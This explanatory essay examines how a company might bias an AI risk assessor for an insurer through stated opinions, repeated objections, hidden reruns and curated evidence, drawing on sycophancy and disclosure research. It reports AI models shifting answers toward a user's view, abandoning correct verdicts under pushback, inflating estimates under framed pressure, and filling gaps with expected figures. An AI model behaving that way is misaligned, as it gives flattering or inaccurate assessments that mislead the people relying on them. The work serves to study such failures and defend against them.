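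Developers also have a commercial reason to tolerate sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the models more and were more eager to use them again. But users will accept only so much sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o after widespread complaints that it agreed too much.

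A requester can reveal the answer it wants in several ways. The company could state its opinion, mention that it makes the battery and needs cover, include documents that call the design "proven", or object whenever the answer is too high. The experiments below mostly test stated opinions and objections, so they provide less evidence about the effects of the requester's role and the tone of its documents.

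### Drift and selection together

Drift moves the average of all runs, and selection exploits the spread around that average. In log-odds, the two add:

average filed answer = average answer to a neutral request − drift − *s* × e(N)

The illustrative assessor from the section on best-of-N selection typically answers 10%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds between reruns. Suppose one sentence about the company's view lowers its answers by 0.3 in log-odds, a figure chosen for illustration.

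| What the company files | Typical figure | Chance of getting under a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| One run, neutral request | 10% | 0.01% |
| Best of 20 runs, neutral request | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| One run, opinion stated | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Best of 20 runs, opinion stated | 5.4% | 23% |

The sentence helps the company about as much as picking the best of nine reruns, and it requires no reruns. When the assessment has to reach a pass mark, either method alone gives the company little chance, but the two together succeed almost one time in four.

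An insurer who reran the company's request would get the same drift, because the sentence is still in the prompt. Averaging the runs would not remove the drift.

### When an opinion counts as evidence

A model that changes its answer after hearing an opinion is not necessarily at fault. The company's engineer knows the battery well, and her opinion may be informative. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change it justifies:

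new odds of a fire = old odds × P(she says "safe" | fire) / P(she says "safe" | no fire)

Suppose the requester calls a battery safe in 60% of the cases where it goes on to cause a fire and in 90% of the cases where it doesn't. Her opinion that a battery is safe should then multiply the odds of a fire by 60/90, or 2/3. If the assessor's estimate was 10% before it saw her opinion, the odds should fall from 1:9 to 2:27, a probability of 6.9%. If the assessor answers 4% instead, its estimate has fallen by about 1.0 in log-odds. Her opinion justifies about 0.4 of that, and the remaining 0.6 is drift.

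If the requester would call the battery safe whatever she knew, the ratio is 1 and the assessor's entire shift toward her view is drift. The more a requester stands to gain, the closer the ratio probably is to 1.

In practice nobody knows these probabilities. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by asking each question in three ways. The first version contains no opinion, the second says that a named person believes a certain outcome will happen, and the third says "I believe" it will. The opinion should carry roughly the same information from either source, so *BASIL* counts only the shift from the second answer to the third as sycophancy. If the battery assessor answered 10%, 7% and 4%, that shift would be about 0.6 in log-odds.

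They tested this on three kinds of question: how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a given culture would accept it. The table gives the average shift toward the stated opinion, in log-odds.

| Model | Shift when a named person holds the opinion | Extra shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | −0.08 | 0.62 |
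| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

An extra shift of 1.16 would move an estimate from 50% to 76%, and one of 0.07 would move it to just under 52%. The sizes of these shifts depend on the method. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question, the smallest Llama's extra shift fell to 0.35 and Haiku's rose to 0.12.

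A simple comparison of GPT-4o-mini's answers with and without the user's opinion would have shown a shift of 0.40, but only a fifth of that shift depended on the opinion being the user's. This distinction matters more for judging the model than for protecting the insurer, because a company that knew about the pattern could write "an outside consultant considers the risk low" and get most of the shift.

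Training that makes a model less swayed by the user's opinion can make it more swayed by someone else's. When Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama on the answers that best fitted Bayes' rule, the extra shift for a user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a named person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66.

Even a fully rational update can mislead the insurer, who already knows that the company thinks its battery is safe. If the assessor has used that opinion to lower its estimate from 10% to 6.9%, and the insurer then applies the same 2/3 ratio to the 6.9%, the insurer counts the opinion twice and arrives at 4.7%.

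The requester can be misled too. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that if an AI system picks examples to fit a person's hypothesis, and the person treats them as independent evidence, the person becomes more confident but no closer to the truth. They tested this with 557 people who had to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three are even. Of those who worked with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences that fitted the rule. An engineer who discusses her battery with an agreeable assessor may sincerely tell the insurer that she has checked the figure thoroughly.

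### Reversing the stance

A direct way to detect drift is to run the same case twice, with opposite opinions. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turn the difference into a score:

*S* = log₁₀ [ P(answer A | user favours A) / P(answer A | user opposes A) ]

A score of 0 means the opinion made no difference, and 0.3 means the model gave answer A twice as often when the user favoured it. The study tested six models on 500 items from each of three sets: disputes in which someone may have behaved badly, pairs of answers to compare, and debate questions. The opinions ranged from "maybe" to "certainly" and were phrased as statements, commands ("consider that...") or leading questions ("isn't it...?").

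Most scores were positive. On the disputes, averages ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which gave the verdict more than three times as often when the user favoured it. Mistral's average of 1.35 on the pairs of answers is harder to interpret because one command produced a score of 5.97. A score that high is possible only if the model almost never chose A when the user opposed it, which makes the formula divide by a number close to zero. If the twelve wordings count equally, that command accounts for over a third of the average.

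Commands that expressed certainty generally had the strongest effect. When Llama 4 Scout compared answers, its score under commands rose from 0.28 with "maybe" to 1.83 with "certainly", but stayed close to zero under leading questions. Bhalla and Gligorić also cite an experiment by Magda Dubois and colleagues (2026), which found much less sycophancy when users asked questions than when they made statements. Asking "what is the risk?" is therefore good practice for an honest engineer, but it protects the insurer only if the insurer controls the wording, because a company that wants the assessor to drift toward its view will state that view in the prompt.

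Some models drift away from the requester's view. On debate questions where the user was certain, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.35, meaning it answered "yes" less than half as often when the user favoured "yes" as when the user opposed it. A requester who noticed this could pretend to hold the opposite view.

Telling a model not to be sycophantic was unreliable, and it made Llama more sycophantic on the debate questions. Showing the model ten worked examples in which it considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked better. This brought most sycophancy scores near zero, though it made Haiku disagree with the user even more. Claude Sonnet still responded to factual evidence after seeing the examples, so it had not simply learned to ignore the user.

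These models gave one-word answers without written reasoning, except in the runs with worked examples, where they followed a written chain of five steps. Neither they nor the models in the other experiments described here estimated a risk. The conversation forecasts in *BASIL* come closest, because the models had to give the probability of an uncertain event.

The test would be easy to apply to a risk file. An insurer could send the battery file to the assessor ten times with "we believe this battery is unusually safe" and ten times with "we believe this battery is unusually dangerous". If the answers centred on 7% and 13%, the gap would be 0.69 in log-odds. With a standard deviation of 0.2 between runs, the margin of error would be about 0.18, so chance could not explain the gap. The insurer should also make some runs with no opinion, because a model may respond more to reassurance than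 to alarm. The gap includes any rational response to the opinion, and it measures only the effect of the cue that the insurer reversed. A favourable tone throughout 200 pages of design documents is much harder to reverse.

### Objecting until the answer changes

A requester can also push back after seeing the answer. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six models to judge which of 200 hotel reviews were genuine, when half were fake. In one condition, the user then only asked "Are you sure?" and requested that the model reconsider. In another, the user claimed the model was wrong and the opposite was true, regardless of what the model had answered.

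The neutral follow-up changed between 4% and 11% of verdicts, depending on the model. The contradiction changed between 15.5% and 34%, averaging 25%. About three-quarters of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Models that write out their reasoning first, such as OpenAI's o3, were not clearly more resistant than the others.

The study's reported fall in accuracy is 6.3 percentage points, but the changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right imply a fall of about 13. The models are also old, and despite the study's title, they had no tools and did no long tasks. The direction of the effect is consistent across all six models, but its size is uncertain.

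The experiment contradicted every verdict, whereas a requester would object only to unfavourable ones. If each objection independently reversed an unfavourable verdict 25% of the time, three objections would reverse it 58% of the time. Jittham tested only one objection, so the 58% figure is a guess. The company could then file the last answer, and the insurer would not see the objections unless it asked for the whole conversation.

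### Changed conclusions and changed tone

Pressure can affect what a report concludes or only how it sounds, and Balani and Panda set out to separate the two. They build on *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a February 2026 experiment by Samuel Asher and colleagues in which two coding agents analysed four published political science datasets with little or no effect to find. The experiment combined two ways of framing the research with four rising levels of pressure. The agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. But when the prompt presented the search for results as a way of reporting uncertainty, they tried many specifications and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the research design left more choices open.

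That result is closer to shopping within a single run than to drift, because the prompt started a search. It also shows why a test of analytical skill is not enough, since the agents that inflated their estimates had already produced stable ones. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to find the truth from resistance to anything other than evidence.

Balani and Panda gave one unnamed model fixed summaries of four kinds of result. The model wrote 30 reports for each combination of summary and instruction. A second model, which had the correct interpretation, judged whether each report's conclusion was wrong and whether its tone had shifted. With a neutral instruction, at most 3% of conclusions were wrong.

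| Data in the summary | Told to find positive signals: wrong conclusion | Told to find positive signals: changed tone | Told to be brutally critical: wrong conclusion | Told to be brutally critical: changed tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 3% | 47% | 97% | 100% |
| An apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 13% | 0% | 83% |
| No effect, large sample | 0% | 90% | 7% | 100% |
| Too little data to tell | 100% | 97% | 70% | 100% |

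Most of the reports behind the 100% figure did not claim a positive effect, so the sycophancy was less extreme than the figure suggests. They wrongly called the result a clean null when the sample was too small to show that. The request for good news rarely led to false claims of good news, but it often led to a more flattering tone around a correct conclusion. That tone doesn't harm an insurer who takes only the number from the report, but it might harm a board that reads only the summary.

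The critical instruction was more effective. In 29 of 30 reports, the model dismissed a real effect, citing the sample size or the suspicious uniformity of the results. A company that wants a low risk estimate might therefore gain more from requesting a ruthless critique of the test that found a hazard than from requesting praise for its battery. A request for rigour would also look respectable if the insurer saw it. However, the evidence that the critical instruction works better comes from one summary and one model.

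### Hiding the requester and the expected answer

The simplest remedy is to keep the assessor from learning what the requester wants. In *BASIL*, the version of each question without an opinion was in effect a blinded run.

Blinding has to cover the expected answer as well as the requester's name. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, a June 2026 study, tested agents on tasks with missing data or code. When the agents were given the published paper, which contained the expected numbers, Claude Code's accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3%, and Codex's fell to 90%. When they also received a prompt encouraging confirmation, Claude Code scored 70% and Codex 60%. The prompt can therefore explain most of Codex's fall but not Claude Code's. There were only ten such tasks, with three runs each, so Codex's further fall from 90% to 60% amounts to nine answers.

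The agents had filled the gaps with numbers from the paper. An old assessment in the battery file that puts the risk at 1% could have the same effect, even if the request is neutral.

The same study suggests that removing names works fairly well. The researchers stripped identifying details from the code and data of 54 published papers and asked the agents to identify the papers. Claude Code identified the title of 18.5% of the papers, and the title, authors, journal and year of 11.1%. Codex never identified all four. A well-known company may be easier to recognise from its own design documents, and an assessor that can't name the company may still guess that the request comes from the manufacturer.

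Blinding also discards whatever the engineer knows that isn't in the file. She can supply most of it as facts, such as a test result or a description of the cut-off circuit, without saying what she thinks the answer should be.

Someone other than the company has to send the request, because a company that runs the assessor itself can put its opinion back into the prompt. If the insurer or an independent intermediary removes the names, opinions and earlier estimates from the file and submits it with a standard question, the company can no longer give the assessor its view or object to the answer, though it can still decide which facts go into the file.

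## Choosing the evidence the assessor sees

An insurer can set the model, the question and the number of runs and still receive a misleading assessment. If the company supplies the evidence file, the company chooses which evidence the assessor receives.

Suppose the company has run ten safety tests on its battery. A safe battery passes each test two times in three, and an unsafe one passes one time in three. Each pass therefore doubles the odds that the battery is safe, and each failure halves them. The battery passed six tests and failed four. Starting from even odds, the results are:

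| Evidence file | Odds of "safe" | Probability of "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| All ten results | 2⁶ × (½)⁴ = 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three failures left out | 2⁶ × ½ = 32 to 1 | 97% |

The assessor reasons correctly about both files. It goes wrong with the second only by treating seven results as all there are.

Leaving out the three failures moves the answer by 2.08 in log-odds. With the illustrative assessor from the section on best-of-N selection, picking the best of 20 reruns gained 0.37, and picking the best of 20 tries that changed the model, prompt and run gained about 1.0. If the insurer reran the seven-result file on five other models, it would get about 97% from each one that reasoned correctly.

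The company left one failure in the file, which barely weakens its case and makes the file look honest. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), a language model plays a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to show a second model acting as judge. In one generated case, the prosecutor discloses evidence that favours the defendant, which helps to persuade the judge that the prosecutor is trustworthy. So a company could also have a model choose which evidence to include.

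The company has several ways to shape the file:

| Method | Battery example |
|---|---|
| Omit a document | Leave out a laboratory memo about a cell that leaked gas |
| Choose among results | Include the best three of five crush tests |
| Summarise selectively | Report that 46 of 50 tests passed, but not that all four failures involved overcharging |
| Set the period covered | Include six winter months of field data and leave out the summer, when most batteries overheated |
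| Try several files | Run the assessor on ten versions, each missing one document, and keep the lowest risk estimate |

Only the last method produces discarded runs. With the others, the company can usually tell from reading the documents which way each document will shift the answer.

Every evidence file leaves something out, and most omissions are harmless. For example, the company has good reason to exclude tests on an early prototype that used different cells. An omission is legitimate if the company would have excluded the tests whatever their results, which is easiest to show if it wrote the exclusion rule before testing began.

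### When hiding a result gains nothing

Hiding a result helps the person who hides it only if the reader infers nothing from its absence. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) modelled a salesman who can withhold information about a product, and found that buyers expect whatever he withholds to be unfavourable.

To see why this forces disclosure, suppose each company has a safety score that it can prove but can't fake, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If insurers assume silent companies have the average score of 50, every company above 50 gains by disclosing. The companies that remain silent then average 25, so those above 25 gain by disclosing too. This process, which economists call unraveling, repeats until every company with a score above 0 has a reason to disclose.

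Similarly, an insurer that knows the company ran ten tests but sees only seven results can assume the other three were failures. It then arrives at 80%, so the company gains nothing by leaving those results out.

Unraveling can survive some cost of disclosure. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure remains an equilibrium as long as the cost never exceeds the value that the worst possible information would imply. Vague evidence is a greater obstacle to unraveling. According to *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026), when senders can prove only part of what they know, many patterns of partial disclosure are possible, depending on how the reader interprets messages that nobody sends.

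People are also less sceptical than the theory requires. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes a 2021 experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin in which senders tended to disclose favourable results and withhold unfavourable ones. This worked because readers weren't suspicious enough when senders disclosed nothing.

### When the reader can't tell whether a result exists

In 1985, the economist Ronald Dye showed that unraveling stops if some senders have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. A company with a bad score can then pass as one that never had a score. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a similar example, in which a seller's tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller who knows the product is poor can keep quiet and appear to have had an inconclusive test.

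Suppose 100 companies apply for cover and 75 of them have a safety score. In equilibrium, the 25 companies that score below 33 stay silent, so the insurer sees 50 silent companies. The 25 with no score would average 50, and the 25 hiding their scores average about 17, so the whole group averages about 33. A company that scores just below 33 would therefore gain nothing by disclosing its score.

More generally, if a share *p* of companies have a score, the cutoff for silence is

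cutoff = 100 × √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*))

| Companies that have a score | Scores that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41 |
| 75% | Below 33 |
| 90% | Below 24 |
| 99% | Below 9 |

The insurer is right about the silent group on average but wrong about nearly every company in it, because it overrates those with bad results and underrates those with none. Even in the last row, where almost every company has a result, the worst companies can still hide theirs.

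An AI assessment is usually closer to Dye's case than to Milgrom's. The insurer can rarely tell whether the company has a crush test it didn't submit, just as it can't tell how many times the company ran the assessor.

### Reading a selected measurement

Once the insurer knows how many tests were run, it can fill in missing pass-or-fail results. Missing measurements need a different correction, because the insurer doesn't know how bad they were.

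*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees a random sample with one who sees the same number of results, but only the highest from a larger set. It finds that the selected sample can be more informative, even when higher results favor the sender, provided the evaluator knows about the selection.

Suppose the company measures a safety margin 20 times, with normally distributed errors, and reports the highest value. On average, this value is 1.87 standard deviations too high, but its standard deviation is only 0.53 times that of a single measurement. An evaluator who subtracts the 1.87 standard deviations therefore has a more precise estimate than one random test would provide. As the number of tests grows without limit, the evaluator's error shrinks to zero.

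Selection hurts the evaluator when errors are exponential with a long tail on the favourable side. The highest of 20 draws then has a standard deviation about 1.26 times that of a single draw, because the best result is often an outlier. Di Tillio and colleagues give the exact condition for cases where one result is reported. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, taking the highest of more draws helps the evaluator when log(−log *F*) is concave and hurts when it is convex.

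This is a limited defence of selection, for three reasons:

- The comparison is with one random test. An evaluator who saw all 20 measurements could average them and get a standard deviation of 0.22, less than half that of the corrected maximum.
- The evaluator has to know that there were 20 tests. One who takes the reported value for a typical result will be wrong by the full 1.87 standard deviations on average.
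- The method of selection matters. If the company instead reports a value drawn only from those above a fixed cutoff, normal errors make selection harmful. An insurer who sees a single number can't tell which method the company used.

### Whether language models notice gaps

An assessor that spotted missing evidence could lower its confidence or request more. Experiments suggest that language models are poor at spotting what is missing, even when given the full record.

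Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested LLM judges on notes of medical consultations. They paired each accurate note with a flawed copy, made by removing, adding or altering a fact. The judge read the consultation transcript and scored both notes. A judge that scored the flawed copy lower in every pair would get a result of 1, and guessing would give 0.5. Eight judge designs got between 0.79 and 0.94 when a fact was added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when one was missing.

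The judge remained unreliable on single notes even when it was asked to check for completeness, gave a score instead of a yes-or-no answer, or voted eight times. Having a model first list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one was in the note, helped more. One version of this method caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, so both versions still missed most notes with omissions.

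The main tests used one family of models and gave them little room to reason before answering. A partial repeat with a second family showed the same gap between omissions and other errors. The judges could compare the note with the transcript, but an assessor given a curated battery file has no complete version to compare it with, so its task is harder.

*CLADE* (2026) gave small models pages that either had no information about the answer or revealed only its general category. Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 83.8% of the time with the uninformative page but only 55.3% with the partly informative one. Granite's rate dropped from 75.0% to 43.3% and OLMo 2's from 45.0% to 18.1%. When the models answered from the partly informative page, they were often wrong. A partial file may therefore be riskier than an empty one, because it gives the model enough to guess confidently.

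Larger models may be more careful, but the evidence is mixed. *EvOrderBench* (2026) asked models which of two actions came first in a video, but gave them only some of the frames. Most open models correctly declined to answer 19 to 75 percentage points less often when the frames showed one of the actions than when they showed neither. For commercial models, the drop was 4 to 9 points. One open model's output stated that no frame showed the second action, then concluded that the first action happened earlier. For text, *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites Joren and colleagues' finding that large models tended to answer when the supplied material was insufficient.

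In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), incomplete evidence slightly raised a model's confidence, in a pattern much like that for complete evidence. Telling a model to abstain when evidence is insufficient may not be enough, because a curated file looks sufficient. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that Setiawan found this instruction worked well in small models when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

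Nobody appears to have tested how much an assessor discounts a risk file when it knows an interested party chose the contents. Researchers could adapt the worked example by generating files with known numbers of passes and failures, removing some failures, and varying whether the assessor knows how many tests were run and who chose the results. An assessor that knows ten tests were run and that the company hides failures should answer 80%, not 97%. The experiment should also let the assessor request documents, since Fox and colleagues gave their judges fixed material.

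### A complete inventory

The company could give the insurer a list of every test before the assessment, including tests whose results it does not supply. The insurer would then know which results exist, as in Milgrom's model, and the company could no longer hide a bad result by pretending it never ran the test. An entry such as "overcharge test: result not supplied" should also help the assessor notice what is missing, since *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models detected omissions much better when a placeholder marked each gap.

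But an incomplete inventory can make matters worse. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked LLM judges to spot answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. The judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both standards, and in some tests they also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as still in force.

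| Judge | Caught from the texts alone, out of 24 | Caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Each judge missed errors that it could have found without the record. Changing "in force" to the true statement "no replacement recorded" did not help. When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma caught most of the errors it had been missing, though the improvement for Claude was not statistically significant. False alarms also returned.

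The experiment covers one collection of documents and an error much simpler than a missing safety test. Still, it suggests that a company could hide a failure more effectively by supplying an official-looking inventory that omits it. The insurer should compare the inventory with records the company doesn't control, such as laboratory invoices or the supplier's count of test cells, and tell the assessor about anything it can't confirm.

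Even a complete inventory of tests doesn't reveal selective summaries, since a listed report can omit its worst measurements. The inventory also depends on what counts as one test. A company that crushes five battery cells and lists "crush testing" as a single entry can still choose which cell to describe.

### Other sources of evidence

The insurer could have the file assembled by someone other than the company, who could ask the laboratories directly for everything they have on the battery. The company then can't choose which of the laboratories' results to include, but it still controls its internal results. Whoever assembles the file also needs a reason to be impartial. An insurer might prefer evidence that justifies a higher premium, and an intermediary that depends on the company for work might overlook a gap in the evidence.

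Another remedy is to let a party with the opposite interest add evidence. If the company files its six passes and the opponent adds all four failures, the assessor's answer returns to 80%. If the opponent finds only two of the failures, the answer is 94%. How well this works therefore depends on the opponent's access to the company's records, and a new battery may have no natural opponent with either the access or the money to search them.

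The assessor must also give both sides proper weight. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested judges on 150 claims whose evidence is labelled as conflicting in a fact-checking dataset. Xu let the judges answer "conflicting" and told them not to force such cases into a single direction. A panel of three still declared 18.7% of the claims supported or refuted, and four individual judges did so for between 21.3% and 48.0% of them. When Xu asked again in a new conversation whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims they had got wrong. Xu could not independently confirm the dataset's labels, so some of those verdicts may have been reasonable.

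An opponent also has to make its evidence hard to overlook. In a pilot with two detective-style stories, *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) found that models favoured conspicuous grounds for suspicion and more often missed less noticeable evidence pointing the other way. A failure reported on page 140 of an appendix may have little effect even though it is in the file.

An assessor that searched for evidence itself would find public material such as recalls, accident reports and research on similar cells. It would not find private test results, and a battery that has not yet gone on sale has little public history. The public record is also selective. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that models trained on a literature dominated by positive results may struggle to recognise flawed work. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025), 24 models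 read the same studies as expert reviewers. The leading models disagreed with the experts' conclusions in at least 37% of cases, and the paper found that models failed to be sceptical of badly designed studies.

### Counting gaps against the company

The insurer could adopt a rule that missing evidence counts against the company. How strongly it should count depends on how often results go missing for innocent reasons.

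Suppose companies withhold every failure, and innocent accidents such as lost files remove 10% of passes. A result is then missing 40% of the time if the battery is safe and 70% of the time if it is unsafe. A missing result should therefore multiply the odds of "safe" by 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, which is nearly as bad as the 0.5 for a failure. If accidents removed half of all passes, a missing result would multiply the odds by only 0.8. The insurer therefore needs to estimate how often accidents remove passes. Even then, an honest company with poor records will have its battery judged less likely to be safe because other companies hide failures.

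The insurer is safer writing this rule down than telling the assessor to be suspicious. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models judge which of two urns a chip came from, partly from another participant's report. Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled how often they treated a report as worthless. The reports were true 80% of the time, so the models should have given them less weight rather than ignored them. An assessor warned about selective evidence might likewise ignore useful test results, and how much it discounted the evidence would also vary between models and runs.

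### Tests that nobody ran

A company that suspects its battery will catch fire when overcharged can avoid a bad result by not running the test. The inventory will still be complete, and neither an opponent nor a search can find a result that doesn't exist. Strict disclosure may even encourage companies to skip tests, because having to reveal every failure makes each test riskier for them.

Di Tillio and colleagues' model gives a reason to tolerate some selection. A sender who can choose which results to show has an incentive to run more tests, and under some conditions the evaluator learns more as a result. But the evaluator has to anticipate how many tests the sender will run, which is difficult for an insurer that knows little about the company's costs.

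The more direct remedy is for the insurer to list the tests that a file must include before it is accepted. The insurer could then see that an overcharge test was missing, and the company could not excuse the omission by saying it had never run one. But the list makes testing more expensive for safe and unsafe companies alike, and it covers only hazards that somebody has thought of. With a new cell chemistry, the company's own engineers may be the only people who know which test to ask for.

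## What a reader can infer when the number of runs is hidden

An insurer that knows how many runs a company did before filing an assessment can correct for the selection. Usually it doesn't know, and a company that stopped at one run can't easily prove it. The insurer has to guess the number of runs, and the company decides how many to do partly by guessing how sceptical the insurer will be. Economists treat this as a game between a sender, who sees every result, and a receiver, who sees only the results the sender shows.

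### One favourable report

Suppose the assessor rates batteries as either "low risk" or "high risk". It answers "low risk" 90% of the time for a safe battery and 30% of the time for an unsafe one, and the insurer starts out thinking that safe and unsafe are equally likely. If the company makes one run and files whatever comes out, a "low risk" report raises the probability of "safe" to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

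Now suppose the company makes ten independent runs in private and files a "low risk" answer if it gets one. Nearly every safe battery will get a favourable report, but so will 97% of unsafe ones, because the chance of ten "high risk" answers in a row is only 0.7¹⁰, or 3%. The probability of "safe" is then

1 / (1 + 0.97) = 51%

| Hidden runs | Probability of "safe" after a favourable report |
|---|---|
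| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 51% |

Each "low risk" answer triples the odds that the battery is safe, and each "high risk" answer divides them by seven. In ten runs, a safe battery typically gets nine "low risk" answers and one "high risk", which puts the odds at about 2,800 to 1. The company therefore knows almost for certain whether its battery is safe, while the insurer, who sees only one of the ten answers, has learned almost nothing.

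### Honest companies lose too

Suppose the insurer covers any battery with at least a 70% chance of being safe. If it doesn't suspect shopping, it takes every favourable report to mean a 75% chance, and companies that hide ten runs per battery get 97% of their unsafe batteries covered, instead of 30% with a single run. If it expects ten runs, it takes every favourable report to mean a 51% chance and refuses to cover any battery, including those from companies that made only one run.

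Most insurers will face a mixture. If some companies make one run and the rest make ten, and the insurer can't tell them apart, a favourable report is worth this much:

| Companies that make one run | Probability of "safe" after a favourable report |
|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 75% | 66% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 0% | 51% |

Once more than about 14% of companies shop, the probability falls below the 70% limit and nobody gets cover.

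An insurer that adjusts the premium instead of refusing cover will still be right on average if it guesses the number of runs correctly, but it can barely tell safe batteries from unsafe ones when makers do many runs. When every maker does one run, the insurer gives safe batteries an average 69% chance of being safe, and unsafe batteries 31%. When every maker does ten, the averages are 51% and 49%, so makers of safe batteries end up subsidizing makers of unsafe ones.

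A company that honestly reports a single run while others shop does even worse. One time in ten, its safe battery will get a "high risk" answer. An insurer who assumes that every company makes ten runs will conclude that all ten came back "high risk" and that the battery is almost certainly unsafe. A company with no wish to mislead may start rerunning assessments to avoid this.

### Paying to prove that nothing is missing

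*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) analyses a biased sender whose results are verifiable but whose research effort the receiver can't observe. The sender chooses in advance how much research to do. The receiver knows the sender's incentives and can work out that amount, so it would treat any missing result as unfavourable. In equilibrium the sender discloses everything, but has to do more research than if the receiver could observe its effort, and is worse off as a result.

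The battery example shows where the extra cost comes from. Suppose the premium depends directly on the probability that the battery is safe. A run that the insurer can observe raises this probability to 75% in 60% of cases and lowers it to 12.5% in the other 40%. The average is still 50%, so the company has no reason to pay for the run. If the insurer can't observe runs but expects one, and the company reports nothing, the insurer assumes the answer was "high risk" and uses 12.5%. The company now has to pay for the run to get back to 50% on average.

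Henry found that the additional research companies do when disclosure is voluntary can benefit society. In that case, a law that forces them to disclose their results could do harm by removing their reason to do it. In other cases, companies withhold evidence, which makes mandatory disclosure more attractive.

As in Milgrom's model, full disclosure depends on a sceptical receiver. The assumption that the sender fixes the amount of research in advance also matters. It suits a clinical trial with a set number of patients better than an AI assessment, which the company can repeat as soon as it dislikes the answer.

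### Why cheap runs make a report worth less

In *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014), the sender decides after each result whether to run another experiment. Each experiment costs the same and gives the correct result with a fixed probability above one half. The sender wants approval whether or not it is deserved, can hide any result, and can't prove that a particular experiment wasn't run. The receiver knows all this and updates by Bayes' rule.

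With these assumptions, a favourable report is informative only because some senders give up. Each "high risk" answer makes a sender more pessimistic about the next run, and senders with bad products get that answer more often. If the battery company starts with the same even odds as the insurer, its first run has a 60% chance of returning "low risk". That chance drops to 37.5% after one "high risk" answer and 31.2% after two, but never falls below 30%. The company keeps going as long as the chance, multiplied by the value of approval, exceeds the cost of a run.

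| Cost of a run as a share of the value of approval | Most runs the company will make | Probability of "safe" after a favourable report |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% to 60% | 1 | 75% |
| 31.2% to 37.5% | 2 | 66% |
| 30.2% to 31.2% | 3 | 60% |
| Below 30% | No limit | 50% |

If a run costs less than 30% of what approval is worth, even a company that is sure its battery is unsafe will keep running the assessment until it gets a "low risk" answer. Every battery then gets a favourable report, so the report carries no information and a rational insurer ignores it. Gao and Xiao's AI analyses cost about $3.50 each, which is 0.0035% of the value of approval if approval is worth $100,000.

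The same calculation explains why identical evidence can be less persuasive from one sender than from another. In Felgenhauer and Schulte's example, a small environmental group may persuade a policymaker with evidence that would not be enough from a large firm. The firm has more to gain, so it would have searched longer.

The receiver can respond by requiring a larger number of favourable results. When experiments are right seven times in eight and approval is worth four times the cost of an experiment, one favourable result makes the sender's claim 87.5% likely to be true. Requiring two raises this to 97%, because senders who have had unfavourable results are more likely to give up before getting a second favourable one.

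This remedy is impractical when runs are very cheap. If approval is worth $100,000 and each run costs $3.50, an insurer would have to require about 8,600 "low risk" answers before collecting them would cost a company with an unsafe battery more than approval is worth. A company with a safe battery would need about 9,600 runs to meet the same requirement, at a cost of roughly $33,000. Cheaper runs wouldn't reduce that cost, because the insurer would have to require proportionately more "low risk" answers. If the insurer is willing to read at most ten reports, no requirement will deter the company with an unsafe battery unless each run costs more than $3,000.

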